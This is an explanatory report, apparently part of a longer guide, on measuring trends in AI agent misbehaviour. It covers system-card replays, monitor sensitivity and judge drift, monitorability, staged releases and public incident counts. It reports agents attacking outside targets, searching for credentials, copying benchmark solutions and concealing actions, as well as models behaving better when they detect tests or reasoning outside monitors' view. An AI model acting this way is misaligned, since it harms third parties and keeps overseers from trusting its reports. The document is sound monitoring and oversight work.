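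OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of agent work, covering 54,218 coding tasks. The new model received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Flags for minor misbehaviour fell by 30%, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. OpenAI published the card on the day it released the model, so the card could not compare the forecast with behaviour in outside use.

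### Why test rates may not carry over

Developers often choose test tasks because they are hard. GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome 3% of the time in one set of simulated workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, while 0.06% of replayed tasks received severe flags. The two rates are based on different definitions, and the hard tasks were meant to show how the model behaves under pressure, not to estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary work.

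Small details of a test can affect the result as much as the model does. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results are in the same card, gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. If an operator's instructions are vaguer than those in the test, the starting rate could therefore be much higher than the test suggests.

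Models can also recognise tests and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. Replays of agent work have sometimes been less convincing. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though these figures are not directly comparable because the original traffic came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, which suggests that awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. This check would miss any awareness that does not appear in the written reasoning.

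Replay also keeps the earlier part of each session fixed, so it can miss misbehaviour that develops from the new model's own choices over many steps, or that begins when users give a more capable agent different work. After internal use revealed new failures in its long-running model, OpenAI built tests from them.

Test results also go out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats evidence as expired when the model, its documents or its tools change, and calls for retesting whatever the change affects. An agent with memory can change even if nobody updates it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent is not the same object of testing from one week to the next. The paper proposes attaching explicit expiry conditions to evidence and making someone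 responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

A frozen set of tasks is useful even if its rate of misbehaviour is very different from the fleet's. If events become more frequent both in real use and on the frozen tasks, the agent has probably changed. If they become more frequent only in real use, the operator should look first at the work, the users and anything the agents have remembered. The frozen set has to include the tools, permissions and starting memory, and the operator should also run it with a copy of the memory that working agents have built up.

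An operator can detect a doubling with fewer test sessions by using hard tasks instead of typical ones. At the fleet's rate, each rerun would need 45,000 sessions to produce 9 expected events. If the agent misbehaves on 5% of a frozen set of hard tasks, 180 sessions produce the same number, which is enough to notice a doubling if the operator knows the original 5% accurately. The operator should keep the tasks secret and out of training data, because a model that has learned them may improve only on the test.

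### Releasing in stages

The best estimate of a new version's starting rate comes from running it on real work alongside the old version. The operator assigns sessions at random to the two versions and uses the same judge for both. A busy week or a new kind of customer then affects both groups, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the new version. Comparing this month with last month would mix that effect with the variation that Williams and colleagues found while a single model was in use.

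The size of the first stage determines how long the comparison takes. For the example fleet, noticing that the new version has doubled the rate, with the same 5% and 80% as before, would take:

| Share of sessions on the new version | Days needed | Extra events in that time if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 455 | 9 |

A first stage of 1% can reveal a severe problem, such as a version that misbehaves a hundred times as often, but it provides almost no evidence about a doubling. Going from 1% to 10% shortens the wait by more than a year and adds about one event. Going from 10% to 50% shortens it by another month and adds eight more events. The operator can combine the stages, starting at 1% for a few days to rule out the most severe problems and then staying at 10% until the count is large enough.

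Random assignment by session does not work well if agents share memory or read one another's work. If agents on the old version copy the new version's cheats, as agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's, the difference between the versions will look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams or repositories avoids most of this, but it makes the sessions within each group less independent, so the comparison takes longer than the table suggests.

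OpenAI restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Restricting use limits the damage from a bad version, but without a comparison group, evaluators cannot separate the model's effect from that of the staff and tasks chosen for the restricted period.

After the full release, the operator can keep a small share of sessions on the old version. In the example fleet, a 5% share would produce about 9 events every 90 days, enough to notice if the old version's rate doubled over a quarter. A rise in both versions would suggest that the work or the judge had changed. If only the new version's rate rose, the likely cause would be a problem with that version or with what its agents have learned since release. The old version will eventually become too outdated or insecure to keep, and the operator will then have to decide whether to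 reset the baseline (discussed in the section on fixed and moving baselines).

Without an old version, the operator has to estimate the starting rate from the first weeks of use, when a slow rise may already have begun. In the example fleet, the first 30 days of the rise average 2.3 events a day instead of 2, so the true doubling by day 100 looks like a 74% increase.

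## Turning transcripts into counts when the judge can also change

The calculations so far assume that every event is counted. In practice, an event counts only if the operator records the session, the judge flags it and a reviewer agrees. A change in any of these steps changes the count, even if the agents behave as before.

### From transcript to confirmed event

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. In March 2026 the company said it covered 99.9% of this traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including the agent's written reasoning. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

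The system covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-level alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, but a five-month total isn't enough to tell whether they were becoming more frequent. An outsider would need monthly counts that exclude the deliberate tests, along with each month's traffic. The zero at the highest level is more informative. By the rule of three, no cases in 20 million independent sessions would put the rate below about 1 in 7 million, provided the judge catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit is about 1 in 3.3 million. The judge's sensitivity to such cases is especially uncertain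 because a scheming agent might try to avoid being caught.

OpenAI has some evidence about the judge's sensitivity, because it flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels. If there had been 30 such reports, flagging all of them would suggest that the judge misses less than about 10% of similar cases. But employees report only the cases they notice, and those are probably easier for the judge to detect too.

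Some cases are also hard to classify. An automated process sent one agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent eventually began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. If reviewers count such a case as an event one month and as confusion the next, the count changes even if the agents' behavior hasn't.

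METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, maintains a wider range of examples in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44, 25 involved both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, the collection includes only incidents that somebody had already found.

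The collection also cannot be used to estimate a rate. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 for the model Mythos Preview and 1 for Opus 4.6. That difference may reflect how many incidents each card described in detail as much as how the models behaved. Severity scores depend partly on a judge, because Claude Opus 4.7 ranks the incidents within each of METR's four severity tiers.

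### Why a doubling barely shows in the flags

Two numbers describe a judge's errors: its sensitivity, and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean sessions that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the number of flags:

flags = sensitivity × true events + false positive rate × clean sessions

Suppose the example fleet's 2 events a day are true events, and the judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean sessions. It then produces 1.8 correct flags and about 10 false ones a day. The table shows how this changes if the events, the judge or both change:

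| Situation | True events a day | Flags a day | Confirmed events a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Events double | 4 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| False positive rate rises to 0.118% | 2 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Events double and sensitivity halves | 4 | 11.8 | 1.8 |

If true events double, the number of flags rises by only 15%. With the test from the previous section, an operator who counted only flags would need about 24 days of data to notice this. The false positive rate would also have to stay constant, because a tiny increase in it would produce the same rise in flags.

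Human review removes this problem. If reviewers correctly reject the false flags, the confirmed count doubles from 1.8 to 3.6, and the operator can notice this in about five days. The operator can also use the reviewers' decisions to measure the false positive rate without extra work, since reviewers reject about ten flags a day.

The benefit depends on reviewing a constant share of the flags. If the number of flags doubles and reviewers can handle only half of them, the confirmed count will be half of what it should be. The operator can correct for this if reviewers choose flags at random and record the share they reviewed. The correction is harder if they start with the flags that look most serious. Reviewers' standards can also change, so the operator should occasionally give them old cases without showing the original decision.

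Review cannot recover events that the judge never flagged. In the last row of the table, true events have doubled while the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 45%. The numbers of flags and confirmed events are the same as at the start, but missed events have risen from 0.2 to 2.2 a day. Conversely, an operator who replaces a judge that catches 45% of events with one that catches 90% will see the confirmed count double, even though the agents have not changed.

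### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

An operator who uses another company's model as a judge may not know when the company updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for distinguishing changes in the judge from changes in the product. Li designed it for judges that score the quality of a product's answers between 0 and 1.

Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers, called anchors. After every few live answers, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the operator records the gap between the judge's score and the human score. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the average gap must come from a change in the judge rather than a decline in the product.

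Li measures the evidence for a shift with an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The operator starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each rescored anchor multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (normal gap − observed gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the operator chooses before seeing the score. Li rescales the gaps to lie between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, a gap that is 0.1 below normal multiplies the total by 1.1, and a gap that is 0.1 above normal multiplies it by 0.9. With an unchanged judge, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. This holds however often the operator looks (the section on checking every day explains why). In the main dataset, the judge scores each answer on five criteria and could become harsher or more lenient on each, so Li runs ten bets. If any total reaches 100, the operator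 concludes that the judge has changed, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Another e-process monitors the live answers. A cheap judge scores all of them, and the main judge scores a sample to correct for the cheap judge's errors. The process raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that quality has fallen by more than 0.05 for some combination of topic and criterion. Li tracks topics separately because a mild decline in one topic did not show up in the overall average.

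The operator then compares the times of the two alarms:

- If only the live answers raise an alarm, the product has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a fixed waiting period after the live answers do, the judge has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm only after the waiting period, the method still blames the product.

When both alarms occur close together, the method attributes them to a change in the judge, even if the product has also declined, because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable.

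Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 answers, changing the judge after the first 300 and repeating each test 60 times. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li calls this a silent version bump, although it was a deliberate switch between two product lines. The new judge's scores were higher by 0.02 to 0.07 on average on four of the five criteria. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five answers, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 answers, or 100 rescorings. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

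In this test, the method never attributed the change in scores to the product, but it could hardly have done so because the process for live answers detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. Li points this out and provides a harder test, in which the same judge received a stricter prompt. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15, which could make a healthy product appear to decline.

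With a waiting period of 50 answers, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of 120 runs. Half of the 120 runs also contained a real decline in the product. A waiting period of 300 answers reduced the errors to 10. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores more than on the first, and the longer wait reduced the errors from 5 to none. Li's abstract gives this last result as 240 correct runs out of 240, but the results table contains only 120.

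The anchors also have to produce an alarm fast enough. In a test that artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, frequent rescoring led to no wrong attributions in the 60 runs where only the judge had changed. With fewer anchors and less frequent rescoring, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of those runs.

Li also applied two older alarm rules to the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compares the average of recent scores with the normal value, and here it ran after every new score. The Page–Hinkley rule adds up departures from the normal value and raises an alarm when the sum has moved far enough. For the main dataset, the results were:

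| Rule | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new model | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The detection figures seem to count only alarms after the change, which would explain why the e-process has 97% here. The z-test raised an alarm in all 60 runs with a changed judge, but in 16 of them it did so before the change. Page–Hinkley detected the new model no more often than it raised false alarms, although it detected 40% on the summaries. It also needed 60 streams without a change to set its limit, while the e-process needed none. Li calls the z-test the industry default but gives no figures on how many operators use it, and did not test a version with a limit adjusted for repeated checks.

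An operator could use the same idea with transcripts as anchors. The fleet handles 300 sessions in about 43 minutes, so the longer waiting period would add little delay. But a random set of 200 transcripts would almost certainly contain no events. The operator would have to include many known events to detect a change in the judge's sensitivity, along with clean sessions that a judge might mistake for events.

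Anchors have several limits. When the operator's standards change, the human labels go out of date and people have to label the anchors again. Li pools the anchors across topics, so a change in the judge that affects only coding tasks, for example, would be harder to detect. The tests used sudden changes in the judge, so they do not show how quickly the method would detect a gradual one. Because the anchors contain only behaviour that people already knew about, they cannot reveal a new kind of misbehaviour.

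### When agents become harder to monitor

Even an unchanged judge can become less sensitive if new agents leave less evidence in their transcripts. The anchors will not reveal this, because they are transcripts from older agents and the judge still scores them as it did before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the relevant property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

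Much of the concern is about written reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given this text outperformed those given only actions, and that models were usually easier to monitor when their reasoning was longer. A judge may therefore lose useful evidence when a model can do more without writing down its reasoning.

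AISI measured this ability with maths problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported. A judge has less to read when a model solves a problem this way, though this does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

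OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write, though they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second.

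In May 2026, AISI concluded that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of that time, but it also identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. None of these findings measures how much sensitivity an operator's own judge has lost.

A change in the judge's sensitivity can have a large effect on a trend. Suppose the fleet's true events double from 2 to 4 a day while the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The confirmed count rises by a third, from 1.8 to 2.4 a day. The operator would need about 36 days at the new level to notice that increase, compared with five days if sensitivity had stayed at 90%.

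A falling count is ambiguous too. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If a new model reduces the fleet's confirmed count from 1.8 to 0.9 a day, the number of true events may have halved, or the judge may be missing half the events it used to catch.

### Testing the judge with known cases

The operator therefore has to measure sensitivity separately and keep measuring it. Searching unflagged sessions for missed events would be too slow. At the start, the fleet has 0.2 missed events a day among nearly 10,000 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 transcripts to find one.

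Testing the judge on transcripts in which the operator already knows an event occurred takes much less work. The operator mixes them into the normal queue, in the same form as live sessions, and records the share the judge flags. Twenty cases are usually enough to show that sensitivity has halved, because the judge would flag about 9 of them instead of 18. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 cases, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before.

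A set of cases drawn only from recorded past events can show that the judge is getting worse, but it will overestimate the share of all events the judge catches, because the judge caught nearly all of these the first time. The operator should add cases found in other ways, such as through employee reports, damage discovered later and deliberate tests.

Published cases can also help. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, and code for scoring a monitor, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But a later judge may have been trained on public cases, so the operator also needs private ones.

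The score in that release, g-mean², multiplies sensitivity by the share of clean cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. It is useful for comparing monitors on a balanced test set but can hide a serious problem when events are rare. If the fleet's judge started flagging 1% of clean sessions instead of 0.1%, the score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, while the number of flags would rise from 12 to about 102 a day. An operator should track sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

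The operator also has to update the set of known cases as the agent changes. An old set is enough to detect changes in the judge, but the operator needs transcripts from the current agent to tell whether it has become harder to monitor. To get them, the operator can run each new version on test tasks that have led to misbehaviour before, and use the state of the test environment afterwards, such as whether a protected file still exists, to determine what the agent did. The operator then checks how many of these confirmed violations the judge flagged.

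An operator can run the judge on the same cases with and without the agent's written reasoning to estimate in advance how much sensitivity the judge would lose if a new model wrote down much less. For example, the judge might catch 90% of the cases with the reasoning and 60% without it.

With a current estimate of sensitivity, the operator can correct the count:

estimated true events = confirmed events ÷ sensitivity

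In the 30 days before the slow rise, the fleet has 60 true events on average, and the operator confirms 54 of them using a judge with 90% sensitivity. Days 71 to 100 have about 111 true events, but if sensitivity has fallen to 60% by then, the operator confirms only about 67. The increase from 54 to 67 could easily be chance. Correcting for sensitivity gives estimates of 60 and 111, and this difference remains clear after allowing for chance variation in the counts and the error from measuring each sensitivity on 100 known cases.

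This calculation assumes that the judge catches live events about as often as it catches test cases. If the test cases are easier to catch, the corrected totals will be too low. The trend can still be right, but only if the difference in difficulty stays about the same.

### What to count besides confirmed events

Precursors can give an earlier warning and might not depend on the judge. For example, a permission system that blocks an agent from deleting a protected file can log the attempt automatically. If the fleet has 20 blocked attempts a day, the operator could notice a 50% increase in a day and a half, compared with two weeks for a 50% increase in events.

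A useful precursor has to be common, measured the same way over time and closely connected to the harm. Blocked deletions are a sensible precursor to lost data, but failed searches probably are not. The operator should check the connection regularly. When deletions rarely destroy data permanently, reviewers can sample recent ones and ask how many would have done so without a backup.

If a new safeguard blocks an action that used to succeed, completed violations become near-misses, and the event count falls even if agents try just as often. Counting all attempts, including the blocked ones, avoids this problem. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI measures attempted cheating with a monitor that reads the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions.

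The mix of permitted actions may also change before events become more frequent. The finance paper *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* measures such changes with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The score is 1 when the observed mix matches the expected one and 0 when the two have no actions in common. Suppose the operator expects 75% reads, 20% edits and 5% riskier actions, and observes 60%, 30% and 10%. The score is about 0.98. Chance variation in a sample of 400 actions would normally lower the score by only about 0.001, so a drop of 0.02 is a clear change even though the score is still close to 1.

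In that paper's simulation, the score gave a much earlier warning than a count of prohibited actions, largely because the mix of harmless actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited ones started to increase. If both had started changing together, the score's warning would have been much less early. The paper also notes that the score can miss harm that leaves the measured mix unchanged, such as when an agent reads the wrong files as often as it used to read the right ones.

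In a large fleet, this measure will pick up even trivial changes in the mix of actions. The example fleet runs 10,000 sessions of 50 steps a day, or half a million actions, so even small shifts will be statistically significant. Most will come from new customers, tools or tasks. The score doesn't show which changes matter, so the operator has to find that out another way.

Clustering can help reviewers find misbehaviour that is not on any list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that splits transcripts into individual actions and has a language model summarise each one without the details of the task. It then places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of agents is much more active than the others. A person looks at examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

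One of their examples shows why a judge may need this help. Some agents on a coding benchmark searched the project's history, found the official solution and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, it called the search "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report that described it.

Using Hodoscope, the researchers found a similar, previously unknown flaw in another benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. This reduces the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23.

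Those cases were far more common than the example fleet's events. In one benchmark, 79 of 4,006 actions by the model under study involved the suspicious search, enough to form a visible cluster. The fleet has about one event in 250,000 actions, so its events would probably not stand out. The tool also relies on differences between groups, so it can miss misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them. Zhong and colleagues compared models and types of task. An operator could instead compare this month's actions with an earlier month's, which might reveal a new habit while it is spreading, although Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

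Once reviewers find a new kind of misbehaviour, the operator can add it to the judge's instructions. In one test, adding examples found with Hodoscope improved weaker judges by up to 6.5 percentage points on a measure of how well they rank misbehaviour above normal behaviour. After such a change, the confirmed count will probably rise because the judge catches events it used to miss. To find out whether the agents have changed too, the operator needs to keep old transcripts and run the new judge on them.

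## Dividing by use: counts, rates and changes in the mix of work

The example fleet runs 10,000 sessions every day, so its event count and event rate rise together. Most real fleets grow, which can raise the count even when the rate is constant. If the fleet kept its starting rate of 2 events per 10,000 sessions but ran 100 more sessions each day than the day before, the average number of events on day t would again be 2 + 0.02t. By day 100 the operator would see twice as many events per day, on average, with no change in how the agents behave.

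Without a measure of use, we can therefore learn little about the agents from a count, however large it is. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If there were 30,000 episodes, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 sessions over 30 million sessions, but 1 in 100,000 over 3 billion.

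The usual remedy is normalisation, either by dividing by exposure or by adjusting for the kind of work. (This is unrelated to normalisation of deviance, which the section on responding to alarms covers.) At the starting rate, the operator expects 2.8 events on a weekday with 14,000 sessions and 0.6 on a Sunday with 3,000. Dividing a month's total events by its total sessions is better than averaging the daily rates, because the average gives that Sunday as much weight as a busy weekday, and a single event on the Sunday makes its rate 3.3 per 10,000.

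### What to divide by

Suppose that over several months the fleet's sessions double in length, from 50 actions to 100, and events rise from 2 to 3 a day. The model also gets faster, so a session takes 18 minutes instead of the 24 it would otherwise need, up from 12. Meanwhile the operator gives write access, the permission to change files or data, to 5,000 sessions a day instead of 4,000. Whether misbehaviour has become more frequent depends on the denominator:

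| Denominator | Use per day before | Use per day after | Change in the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | +50% |
| Sessions with write access | 4,000 | 5,000 | +20% |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 3,000 | none |
| Actions | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | −25% |
| Tokens processed | 13 billion | 51 billion | −62% |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, increase the most here because an agent typically rereads the whole session at every step, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Counting only newly written tokens would give a result closer to the one for actions.

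All five results are correct, so an operator who chooses the denominator after seeing the data can report almost any trend. To detect a change in the agents, the operator needs a denominator that rises and falls in proportion to the number of events when the agents stay the same. Data from a stable period can help identify one. If sessions with 100 actions each have about twice as many events as sessions with 50, actions are a good choice. If both have about the same number, sessions are better. If events per session grow faster than session length, neither works well, and the operator should compare sessions of similar length.

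The choice of denominator also depends on who will use the rate. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent faces a 50% higher risk than before, even if each action has become safer. Dividing by actions also has a practical weakness, because the rate can rise without any change in the agent's work, such as when a software update combines five file reads into one call.

Dividing by the number of opportunities to misbehave comes closest to measuring the agents' own tendencies. An agent without write access cannot delete the wrong file, so including read-only sessions lowers the deletion rate. If a new customer doubles daily sessions by adding 10,000 read-only ones, deletions per session halve, while deletions per session with write access stay the same. The drawback is that each kind of event needs its own denominator. For deletions it is sessions with write access, but for lies about the agent's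 work it is all sessions, because an agent can lie in any of them.

Public figures can reverse in the same way. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks news reports of harm from AI. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' finances, so the fall doesn't show that AI is causing less harm per use. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the counts come from clusters of news articles about the same event. Both the incident count and the total therefore depend on what editors decide to cover.

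### When the mix of work changes

As the earlier example of communication and debugging tasks showed, a shift towards riskier work can raise a fleet's rate by itself. A shift the other way can hide a real increase. Suppose 9,000 of the example fleet's daily sessions are low-privilege, with 1 event per 10,000 sessions. The other 1,000 are high-privilege, with access to customer data or live systems, and have 11 events per 10,000. Together they produce the fleet's 2 events a day. The table shows two ways in which this could change:

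| Situation | Events from low-privilege sessions | Events from high-privilege sessions | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,000 sessions: 0.9 | 1,000 sessions: 1.1 | 2.0 |
| More high-privilege work, same rates | 6,000 sessions: 0.6 | 4,000 sessions: 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Less high-privilege work, both rates double | 9,900 sessions: 1.98 | 100 sessions: 0.22 | 2.2 |

When high-privilege work expands, the total rises to two and a half times its starting value, and an operator who blamed the model for the rise would gain nothing by going back to an older version.

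When high-privilege work shrinks, the total understates the increase in risk. Here, agents have become twice as likely to misbehave on every kind of work, but the total rises by only 10%. With the 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection used earlier, the operator would need about 320 days to detect that rise. If both rates had risen by half instead of doubling, the total would have fallen from 2 to 1.65, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

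The move towards low-privilege work may even be a reaction to the problem. If staff notice that agents have become unreliable and stop giving them sensitive tasks, this keeps the total down, and anyone who looks only at the total will miss the change.

### Adjusting for the mix

The most direct remedy is to keep a separate count for each kind of work, or stratum. If both rates double, the 9,900 low-privilege sessions go from about 1 event a day to 2, which the operator could notice in nine days. The 100 high-privilege sessions normally have only 0.11 events a day, so noticing the doubling there would take about 82 days.

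An operator who wants a single number can apply the current rates to a standard mix, such as the original 9,000 and 1,000 sessions. The result is the number of events the fleet would have had if the mix of work had not changed. Epidemiologists use the same method, direct standardisation, to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

Another option is to keep today's mix and apply the old rates to it:

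expected events = (low-privilege sessions × old low-privilege rate) + (high-privilege sessions × old high-privilege rate)

The operator then subtracts the expected events from the observed ones. For the three situations, the methods give these daily figures:

| Situation | Observed | Standard mix | Expected | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| More high-privilege work, same rates | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
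| Less high-privilege work, both rates double | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Both methods show no change in the agents when only the mix has changed, and both reveal the doubling, but chance affects the standard mix more. With 100 high-privilege sessions a day, the standard mix counts each event from those sessions ten times to represent the original 1,000. After 30 days, its estimate of 4.0 events a day has a standard error of about 0.9, or 22%. The observed count over the same 30 days is 66, give or take about 8, or 12%. Observed minus expected is therefore usually better for raising an alarm quickly, and it needs only about eight days to reveal the doubling. The standard mix is more useful for comparing several months, because its weights stay the same.

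The accuracy of the expected count depends on the accuracy of the old rates. If the operator estimated them from 30 days of data, the high-privilege rate came from about 33 events and has a standard error of about 17%. After the move to 4,000 high-privilege sessions, the operator would expect 150 events in 30 days, but error in the old rates makes that figure uncertain by about 23 events, compared with about 12 from chance variation in the new count. A large change in the mix can therefore produce a false alarm even after adjustment, because the operator had little data on the work that has expanded. An entirely new kind of work has no old rate, so the operator has to count it separately until it has one.

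A single adjusted number can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose the rate doubles only for the 100 high-privilege sessions. The difference between the whole fleet's observed and expected counts then rises by just 0.11 a day, and the operator would need more than a year and a half to notice it, compared with 82 days using that group's own count. Li's test of a product's overall average missed a mild decline in one topic for the same reason.

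Splitting the work too finely causes the opposite problem, leaving too few events in each group. With 50 equal groups, each would have an event about every 25 days, and a doubling of one group's rate would take 225 days to notice. If the operator accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm in each group, a round of checks would produce two or three false alarms on average. A few groups with very different rates, plus one total adjusted for the mix of work, are usually enough.

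Operators should group sessions by things settled before the session starts, such as permissions, type of task and customer. If they group sessions by what the agent did, a change in its behaviour moves sessions between groups and can be mistaken for a change in the work. Broad groups can still hide changes in the work, because high-privilege work may shift from routine database queries to changes in live systems within the same group.

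### Incidents reported in public

Outsiders usually have no data on sessions, let alone on the mix of work. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, tried to track misbehaviour without such data by counting cases that people had posted on X, formerly Twitter. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as disobeying an instruction or concealing an action.

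The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed about 95% of them, leaving 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the credibility of the evidence in each report from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which misbehaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the researchers merged those about the same case, which left 698 incidents.

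They compared the first 32 days with the last 32:

| Measure | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Possible reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 possible reports | 21 | 60 | 2.9 times |

The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in one period with every day in the other. The later day had more incidents in about 99% of these pairs. The same test on the daily ratio of incidents to possible reports gave a p-value below one in a billion.

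They also fitted a Poisson regression, which here assumes that incidents grow by a constant percentage. It estimated growth of about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjustment for the daily numbers of possible reports and negative posts. The daily counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. A model that accounted for this gave much weaker evidence for the trend, though the trend was still significant (p = 0.006).

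The harder problem is to explain the increase. The number of incidents that people report is a product of three things:

reported incidents = use of agents × misbehaviour per use × share of cases that users post

If the use of agents had tripled and the share of cases posted had risen by 63%, posted incidents would have increased by a factor of 4.9 with no change in how often agents misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents and changes in reporting are among the possible causes of the increase. They also write that they lack "denominator data", the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

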